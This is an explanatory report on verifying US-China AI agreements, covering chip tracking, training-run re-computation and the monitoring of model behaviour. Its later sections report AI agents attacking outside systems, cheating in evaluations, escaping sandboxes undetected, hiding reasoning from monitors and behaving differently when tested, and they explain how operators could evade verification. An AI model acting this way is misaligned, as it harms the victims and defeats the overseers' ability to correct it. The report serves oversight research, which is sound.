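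Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the server is from the country being ruled out. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, since even the island province of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and delays from ordinary network equipment can take up much of that time.

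Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. *Should We Track AI Chips?* is CSET's own paper on the subject. Twenty miles corresponds to a signal round trip of a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is enough to show that chips have left Malaysia for China, but not that someone has moved 8,000 of them from a declared data centre to a warehouse across town, which is the case an arms-control inspector would worry about most.

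The secret key is the other weakness. Anyone who extracts it can put a small device near the server and have it respond in place of a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has such a key but think existing chips would probably not withstand an attack by a determined state. In 2024 they estimated that chips with better protection were at least two years away, and that replacing most of the world's stock would take over a year more. Their quicker alternative is to fit a separate secure processor next to each existing chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate one to two years for development and another for production and fitting. But somebody would first have to find the chips, and each side would have to trust that the other had not built a back door into the device.

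A simpler commercial version already exists. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool combines signal delays with data that servers send about their own operation, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small part of the millions in existence. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The customer installs the software, so a smuggler can leave it off. But if a large group of registered chips suddenly stopped reporting, a visit would still be worthwhile.

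### The Chip Security Act and China's response

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require it for exported advanced AI chips. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), negotiators included the act in the annual defence bill they released on 8 December. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill, and Bloomberg expected them to pass the new export controls within days.

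The requirement may turn out to be mild. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips could satisfy the draft. A company's own statement is much weaker evidence than the other two. Inspections may also be unreliable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, and that an operator who knows the date can move chips beforehand. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

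The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking can work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes his account easier to believe, at least for basic location checks. In December, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with the company's chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

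Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking would burden honest companies, including with false alarms, while experienced smuggling networks carried on. This is partly right, since the networks already know how to hide the final buyer. But a rule that covered every exported chip would make smuggling harder, because the networks would have to explain or conceal each missing chip. The article also warns that tracking could create new security threats, which is a stronger objection. Any feature that lets an outsider query a chip gives attackers something to probe, and operating data could show a rival when a customer is training a model.

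China raised the security objection well before Congress acted. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users or be disabled remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS thinks such features could push buyers towards suppliers in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Beijing can also restrict imports itself, or make companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of getting American ones. Either choice would shrink the share of China's computing power that an American tracking system could cover.

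The act is also one-sided, because it covers only chips that leave the United States. Beijing would learn nothing from it about the much larger number that stay there. A government that would reject a device as a condition of purchase might accept the same device under a treaty, provided both sides could examine the design and see the results. CNAS (2024) suggested a milder incentive for companies, which would exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

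### Concentrating chips in monitored sites

The strictest proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to put almost all AI chips in declared, monitored facilities, which would leave few to search for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would find existing chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation.

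The numbers are reasonably consistent. On the assumptions used above, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations but almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who secretly linked ten such sets could reach 10²⁴ in six months, so inspectors would still have to look for clusters of small sites. A declared facility with 100,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in seven hours, so at large sites inspectors need to check what the chips are doing as well as count them correctly.

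Better training methods would erode these limits as well. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable over time, so they would also restrict some AI research. They acknowledge that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

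Even a government that shared their fears might object to the details. A university with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one room would be over the limit. Foreign inspectors would have continuing physical access to machines that process medical records and perhaps military data, and a few very large sites would be tempting targets for sabotage. Scher and Thiergart reply to part of this that companies could still own their chips and use them remotely, because concentration concerns only where the chips are. Companies would keep that access only as long as the host government did not cut it off.

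A looser version would require much less of both countries. They would declare sites with more than perhaps a thousand chips and allow random counts at short notice. Inspectors can read serial numbers without seeing model weights or training methods, which China is least willing to open to outsiders. The first declaration would be the difficult step. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, an honest Chinese list would include hundreds of thousands of chips that reached the country in breach of American law, and their owners would be unlikely to register them without a promise that Washington would not use the list against them.

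## Checking what the chips are used for

After counting the chips, an inspector still has to tell whether a large site is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model beyond the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The inspector must do this without learning the model's weights, training data or code, the things a developer's rivals most want to steal.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four claims that an inspector must confirm: the operator did the work it declared, that work followed the rules, the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and there are no hidden data centres. Chip tracking addresses the last claim. A cheat will exploit whichever claim inspectors check worst. If they would catch a false record 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre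 only 20 per cent of the time, a careful cheat builds the hidden data centre, and the real detection rate is about 20 per cent.

### Six approaches

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, each of which could in principle test all four claims.

AI chips can produce evidence about the computations they run. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which can log what the chip does and sign the log with a secret key. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put encrypted data into a chip that will run only a program they have both approved. This approach gives the closest view of the computation, but the inspector has to rely on the chips being inspected, and their security record is mixed at best. In 2024, Intel reported 55 newly found vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Many hardware flaws can be removed only by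 replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Network taps copy data from the cables between chips or servers so that an inspector can compare the traffic with the declared work. Technicians could add taps between servers in existing data centres. The links between individual chips, however, are proprietary and carry about a terabyte a second. A tap there could store only a small sample, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chip to fit it.

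Analogue sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. A chip that draws more power than its declared work needs may also be doing other work. The sensors are simple, but their readings are hard to interpret because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the work. Baker and colleagues therefore pair sensors with re-running a sample of the declared work on trusted machines. Researchers are beginning to get suitable data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw, including some in which training is hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

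The remaining approaches rely on people. Whistleblower programmes give staff a protected way to report violations, and an agreement could guarantee staff regular meetings with inspectors and let them see their employer's declarations. Interviews may expose staff who are hiding something if their accounts contradict one another. National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's consent, though third countries would struggle to check their findings. All three approaches work better when many people are involved in a project. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. A state could still use a small, loyal and closely watched team, and automation will make small teams more capable.

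Baker and colleagues call the six approaches "largely independent". If two methods each miss a violation half the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it only a quarter of the time, but if one trick defeats both, the second method adds nothing. Chip features and whistleblowers are about as independent as two methods can be, since a back door in a processor does not stop a technician from reporting a violation. Taps and sensors are less independent because both depend on physical access to the same building and on trusted machines to analyse the data. A small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would make spying harder. The six approaches therefore probably provide closer to three independent assurances than six, one from the chips, one from the added devices and one from people.

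### Re-running a random sample

The best-developed way to check a declared training run is to repeat small parts of it. A run of 10²⁶ operations, for example, occupies 100,000 chips for 29 days.

1. The operator declares its code and data, and during the run it regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete snapshot of the model's state. The checkpoints divide the run into, say, 10,000 segments of about four minutes each.
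2. The operator computes a cryptographic hash of each segment's record. A hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, calculated from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, and the hash does not reveal the file. The operator then hashes the hashes together in pairs, and those results in pairs, until one number is left. It gives this number, the root, to the inspector, and can no longer alter any segment unnoticed.
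3. Only now does anyone choose which segments to check. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, takes its random numbers from the next block of a public ledger, which did not exist when the operator committed itself. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, can also use a public source of random numbers. Two governments could instead use the coin-flip method that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them.
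4. The operator loads the chosen segments onto a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides have secured. With each segment it supplies the 14 or so other hashes that connect it to the root.
5. The cluster restores the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the declared data and compares the result with the checkpoint that the operator saved at the end of the segment. The inspector learns only whether they match.

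Repeating a training segment may not reproduce the saved result exactly. Chips add up long lists of numbers in varying order and round as they go, so the order slightly affects the total. *SciCheck* therefore measures the distance between the repeated result and the saved one, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. This relative distance is very small for a segment that the operator reported honestly, but not for one that the operator invented or trained on other data.

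The arithmetic is the same as for spot-checking a chip registry. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the chance that 300 random samples miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In this run, 1 per cent of the time is seven hours, long enough for a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations. To detect a tenth as much cheating with the same probability, the inspector needs roughly ten times as many samples. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 samples would detect a false-record rate of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent confidence.

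Checking the samples takes more computation for a longer run, even though the number of samples stays the same. Repeating 300 segments out of 10,000 takes 3 per cent of the original computation, so a trusted cluster of 3,000 similar chips would need the full 29 days. Shorter segments take less computation to repeat but require more checkpoints. One checkpoint of a trillion-weight model, including the running averages that the training software keeps, takes up perhaps 14 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would take up 140,000 terabytes.

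*SciCheck* saves space by having the operator commit after each full pass through the data, keep the segments drawn for checking and delete the rest. Developers of frontier models often use most of their data only once, so they would have to commit on a timetable instead. With daily commitments, the operator would hold about 5,000 terabytes at a time. But if a whistleblower comes forward a month later, the inspector can re-examine only the segments already drawn.

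### What a matching sample leaves open

Sampling covers only what the operator has declared, so finding undeclared chips still depends on the methods for tracking and counting them.

An inspector can look for hidden work on declared chips by checking that the declared work is real and fills nearly all the available chip time. An operator can undermine this check by understating how fast its chips run. Suppose they reach 40 per cent utilisation but it declares 30 per cent. A run of 10²⁶ operations then appears to take 39 days instead of 29, which leaves almost ten days for a secret run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Every segment the inspector samples would still match the declared work. Timing the segments on identical hardware would expose a simple lie about speed, but the operator could also pad the code it submits with useless calculations. Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest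 of these tricks to counter.

An operator can also fake the record, for example by joining segments from two different runs and presenting them as one. Only the segment at the join is false, so an inspector who checks 300 segments out of 10,000 has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. A better defence is to check every segment with a test that takes little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Other fakes rely on carefully arranged data or a specially chosen starting point. The inspector can therefore require a random data order and a random starting point, and can check that each checkpoint fits the data it was just trained on better than other data. Random ordering does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run, a method developers now use a good deal. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited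 experiments, and a new kind of fake might get past all of them.

The tolerance for rounding creates a further gap, which is easiest to see in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose. The gateway would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, hash everything that passes, and give the inspector only the hashes. The inspector could later demand any record and have a trusted cluster replay it. Each side would watch the gateway through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not prevent the training itself.

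The operator could still smuggle data in the tiny variations that the replay has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that always gives exactly the same output for the same input would prevent this. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software in April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

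However, exact replay normally needs the same type of chip, and a Chinese inspector may not trust an American chip, or an American inspector a Chinese one. Imitating the chip in software avoids this problem, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said it costs around 10,000 times as much.

The trusted cluster has to hold the real weights, data and code, so confidentiality depends on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and guard the machines while the operator controls the room around them. The operator would search people as they leave, block radio signals and let out only a few bits of information, such as "pass" or "fail". This seems workable for one room, but Baker and colleagues still list building even a small cluster that two rivals trust as an open problem. Checking a model in public use would also mean storing customers' questions, some of which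 are private.

A cruder method, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, avoids most of this by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between them. By Cankaya and colleagues' figures, such a group needs to send out about 50 megabytes a second to serve text to customers. In conventional training of a trillion-weight model, each group would have to pass on about two terabytes of updates at every step, which would take 11 hours over a link of that speed, and a run has many thousands of steps. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Newer training methods compress the updates and send them less often, so the limit would have to tighten over time.

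### Checking that the released model is the tested model

It is easy to check whether a downloaded copy of an open-weight model is the version that was tested. The testers publish the hash of the file they examined, and anyone who downloads the model can compute its hash and compare the two.

For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the developer first gives the inspector a hash of the weights. A secure machine checks the weights against the hash, runs the evaluation and signs the result. After the model's release, the machine takes a random sample of the answers that customers received, regenerates them from the same weights and compares the two versions. If another model produced one answer in a hundred, 300 samples would probably include at least one, although a short answer may not differ enough from the regenerated version to show that another model produced it.

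The inspector has to check that the code, as well as the weights, matches what was tested. Otherwise the developer could add a few lines that send safety-related questions to a more cautious model. Developers also routinely compress their models to save money and retrain them to correct faults, and each change produces a new hash. An agreement would have to say which changes require a new test, or developers would have to retest after every change to avoid a breach.

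Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The pilot used confidential computing to run safety evaluations. All the participants wanted it to succeed, so the weak security of today's chips mattered much less than it would between rival states.

### What is ready

Two years ago Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Since then, some have become small prototypes. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of H200 chips. The paper also describes a test site run by a start-up, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment fitted to racks of H100 servers. That team controls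 the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The gateway is less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software at 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower than a single typical data-centre link. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device within months.

| Method | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now | No new technology, but a small loyal team could defeat them |
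| National intelligence | Usable now | Already in use; hard for other countries to check |
| Inspectors inside laboratories | Usable now if both governments consent | Simple, but exposes trade secrets |
| Confidential evaluation of a model | Usable now between friendly parties; years of engineering between rivals | The British pilot worked with willing partners |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Some engineering, probably less than the methods below | Scher and Thiergart expect only minor changes to existing equipment |
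| Re-running random segments | Years of engineering | Pilots cover a rack; padding and fake records remain unsolved |
| Power and other sensors | Years of engineering | Readings do not translate simply into operations |
| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Years of engineering | Nobody has tested a complete device |
| Taps between individual chips | Speculative | Needs redesigned hardware and a way to interpret the data |
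| Chips that certify all their own work to a rival state | Speculative | Poor security record; may mean replacing millions of chips |

The grades assume an opponent with a state's resources. A national regulator checking a company in its own country could use the methods in several of the lower rows sooner, because it could trust the chip supplier and punish tampering.

### Who would do the checking

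The quickest option is for each country to inspect the other. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff and examine equipment, and would have read-only access to code, internal messages and records of what the chips are doing. The article points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads for over two decades.

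The comparison is useful, but it makes the proposal look better than it is. Those inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid the design, but an inspector with access to a laboratory's code would see the design itself. Laboratory inspectors would also rely largely on the company's own monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it had full access to its own records. A visiting team might do better at spotting a deliberate training run, which uses far more chips and leaves evidence in purchases, schedules and staffing. It would be less likely to notice a modest experiment labelled as something else.

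A neutral country could host and staff the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues think operators would more readily trust a third party not to steal. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. But few neutral countries have many people who understand frontier training, and those people may hope to work for the companies they inspect. Using neutral staff also would not settle whether the chips in the cluster contain a back door.

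The most ambitious option is a permanent agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would begin with evaluations, strengthen the network and agree on safeguards. Monitoring would follow, then trial inspections of data centres. Countries would have an incentive to join because those without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

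That incentive would work on most of the world but poorly on the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. American companies design the leading chips, and China is building its own industry to escape foreign controls. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency would have to begin with the equivalent of those nuclear powers. If it found a violation and, like the IAEA, referred it to the UN Security Council, either the United States or China could veto any response.

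Some of the IAEA's methods may still carry over. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines them one by one. Cameras, seals and surprise visits would work reasonably well in a data centre. Material sampling is harder to copy, because uranium enriched for a bomb is measurably different from reactor fuel, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model is unchanged. An AI agency would also depend on its members for tips. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

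Combining the three therefore looks more practical than relying on any one of them. The two governments could inspect each other first, since they have the expertise and the motive, and use a cluster in a third country for the most sensitive comparisons. A standing agency could take over once there were procedures worth standardising.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Chatham House objects that China cannot accept outside access and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry. If this is right, most of this engineering would be pointless.

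For China, much depends on what "access" means. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours independent checks that expose neither model weights nor trade secrets. Hashes and a trusted cluster are meant to allow roughly this kind of check, though a scholar's article does not commit the Chinese government. Dong also warns that arms-control inspections offer only limited guidance for AI. AI Frontiers answers the worry about exposing secrets by arguing that states can already steal most of what an inspector would see. This is a weak argument to put to a security ministry, because a country that suspects theft does not usually respond by granting more access.

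American incentives may be less fixed than the objection implies. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support developing tools for pacing automated AI research internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not do the same. Reliable verification would change the incentive for someone who reasons this way.

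*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published by the law and policy site Just Security, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that rules can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The first argument depends heavily on the second. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat, G what a country gains from cheating undetected, and L what it loses if caught. A country can expect to lose by cheating when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, L has to be more than a nineteenth of G. With a 20 per cent chance, it has to be more than four times G. A government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world will put G so high that no realistic penalty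 deters it, unless it also believes that winning could end in disaster for itself.

Both governments would also need an institution to carry out the checks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no US institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. It also finds that at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies are involved, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. A US and a Chinese institute could run a joint trial on one rack of chips, using a model that neither side minds revealing. The trial would not need a treaty and would help the institutes identify specific disagreements.

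## Watching how models behave

Somebody has to watch a model at work to find out whether it will deceive its operators or attack a computer it was supposed to leave alone. Re-running training segments can confirm that a developer trained the model it declared, but it can't show how that model will behave, and a count of chips reveals even less. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

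People can watch how a model behaves from inside the company that builds it, in tests before its release, or from outside through the interface customers use.

### Inside the developer

Developers can keep a transcript of each session in which a model trains or works for staff, including the instructions, the model's replies, its tool commands and their results, and any chain of thought it writes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly have a second language model review the actions, the chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is useful because it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, notes that it helps detect reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task.

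Monitoring can raise an alert within seconds of a model's action or many months later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes blocking controls, which can stop an action before it takes effect, from asynchronous monitoring, which reviews transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's new alarm system, which has a 30-minute limit for dismissing an alarm, falls between the two.

Retrospective searches are much slower. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had got into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August, about seven months later, while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481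 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Monitoring also fails if nobody switches it on. Anthropic's August report disclosed an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unrestricted and unmonitored. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists this among the August report's notable admissions.

Few outsiders see any of this material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in February and March 2026 in which METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team and had no veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

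A friendly government might negotiate similar places for its own experts. A rival government would probably get incident notices and perhaps totals, but not the transcripts, because they contain research code and customers' data as well as evidence of misbehaviour.

### In tests before release

When an institute tests a model before release, its staff keep transcripts of the tests, and the developer usually learns the results. The main advantage of testing at this stage is that the institute can raise an alert before the public has the model. But it examines one version for a limited time, and it does not see how the developer's staff or customers use the model later.

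The developer also decides much of what an outside tester can learn. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, it had API access to the model, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR's observations date from 23 September but were published on 9 November, after Anthropic had reviewed and edited the summary and METR had approved the final text. Another government that relied on the published summary would have waited almost seven weeks for them.

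Tests can give misleading results even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the task may appear to have a skill it lacks. Testing can also be dangerous. After agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people in July, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

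Tests can also miss rare misbehaviour. An institute that sees none in a thousand random tests can rule out only rates above roughly 0.3 per cent, with about 95 per cent confidence, by the same arithmetic as for sampling chips and training segments. If customers start ten million sessions a day, a rate just below that would mean almost 30,000 sessions with misbehaviour daily. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use.

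The British government's institute, UK AISI, already tests American developers' models, so this kind of access is plausible between allies. Access for third countries is more limited. In May 2026, UK AISI agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings, which is much less than sharing transcripts. The Chinese and American governments would each find it hard to get the other country's unreleased models to test.

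### From outside, through public interfaces

Anyone with an account can send a released model test questions and record the answers. A government could repeat the same questions every day and notice within hours if the model's behaviour changed. But it would see only its own sessions, and often only a summary of the model's chain of thought or none of it. It would also be testing the developer's safeguards along with the model, so a refusal might come from a separate filter.

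Testers cannot always buy an account. Anthropic, for example, does not sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive counts this policy among the company's costly safety measures. Open-weight models can be tested without an account. An American institute can download a model from DeepSeek and test it on its own chips for as long as it likes, although it cannot see what other people do with their copies. The US government can therefore examine many Chinese models more closely than the Chinese government can examine American ones.

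Outsiders can also detect an AI agent by the damage it does, but this tends to be slow. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) notes that independent researchers only recently discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. A victim may also see the damage without knowing whose model caused it, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

### How often monitors miss something

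The best recent evidence on reliability comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

In one experiment, researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Monitoring the chain of thought cannot detect reasoning that never appears there. OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but told Mills (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026)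 that it had not intended this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become still harder to monitor.

The institute also explicitly instructed models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers have no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

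A further experiment tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, without raising an alarm. The monitor had access to the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The rate was 32 per cent for an unreleased model that the institute calls DERWENT, whose developer it does not name.

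The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of test runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The model escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The change from earlier models is therefore more informative than the rate itself. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

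### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that it is being tested. In one pre-release test, UK AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its operators' intentions, in 96 per cent of cases. *KI-Modelle* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, infers that the model behaves differently in tests than in use. That may be true, but the 96 per cent figure doesn't establish it, because a model can raise the possibility of a test and still act as it otherwise would have.

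Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and an AI judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic does not estimate how the choices changed or by how much. A regulator would need that estimate, because if awareness makes a model more careful in 43 per cent of tests, its real conduct is worse than the results suggest.

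Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British institute's July incident in simulation. The model often attacked after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think the setting is simulated. This seems right, since an agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation can do real damage.

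OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company says it therefore supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. A foreign institute can copy the fixed tests but would need access to the company to copy the other methods.

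### What METR made of Anthropic's assurance

In its August report, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not very capable of acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks its controls would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm. It lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

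In October, METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. An assurance based mainly on limited capabilities becomes outdated as models improve, which in 2026 can take a few months.

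METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign ministry that read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring. METR worked only from the internal report, without the closer access its staff received in October, and describes its review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

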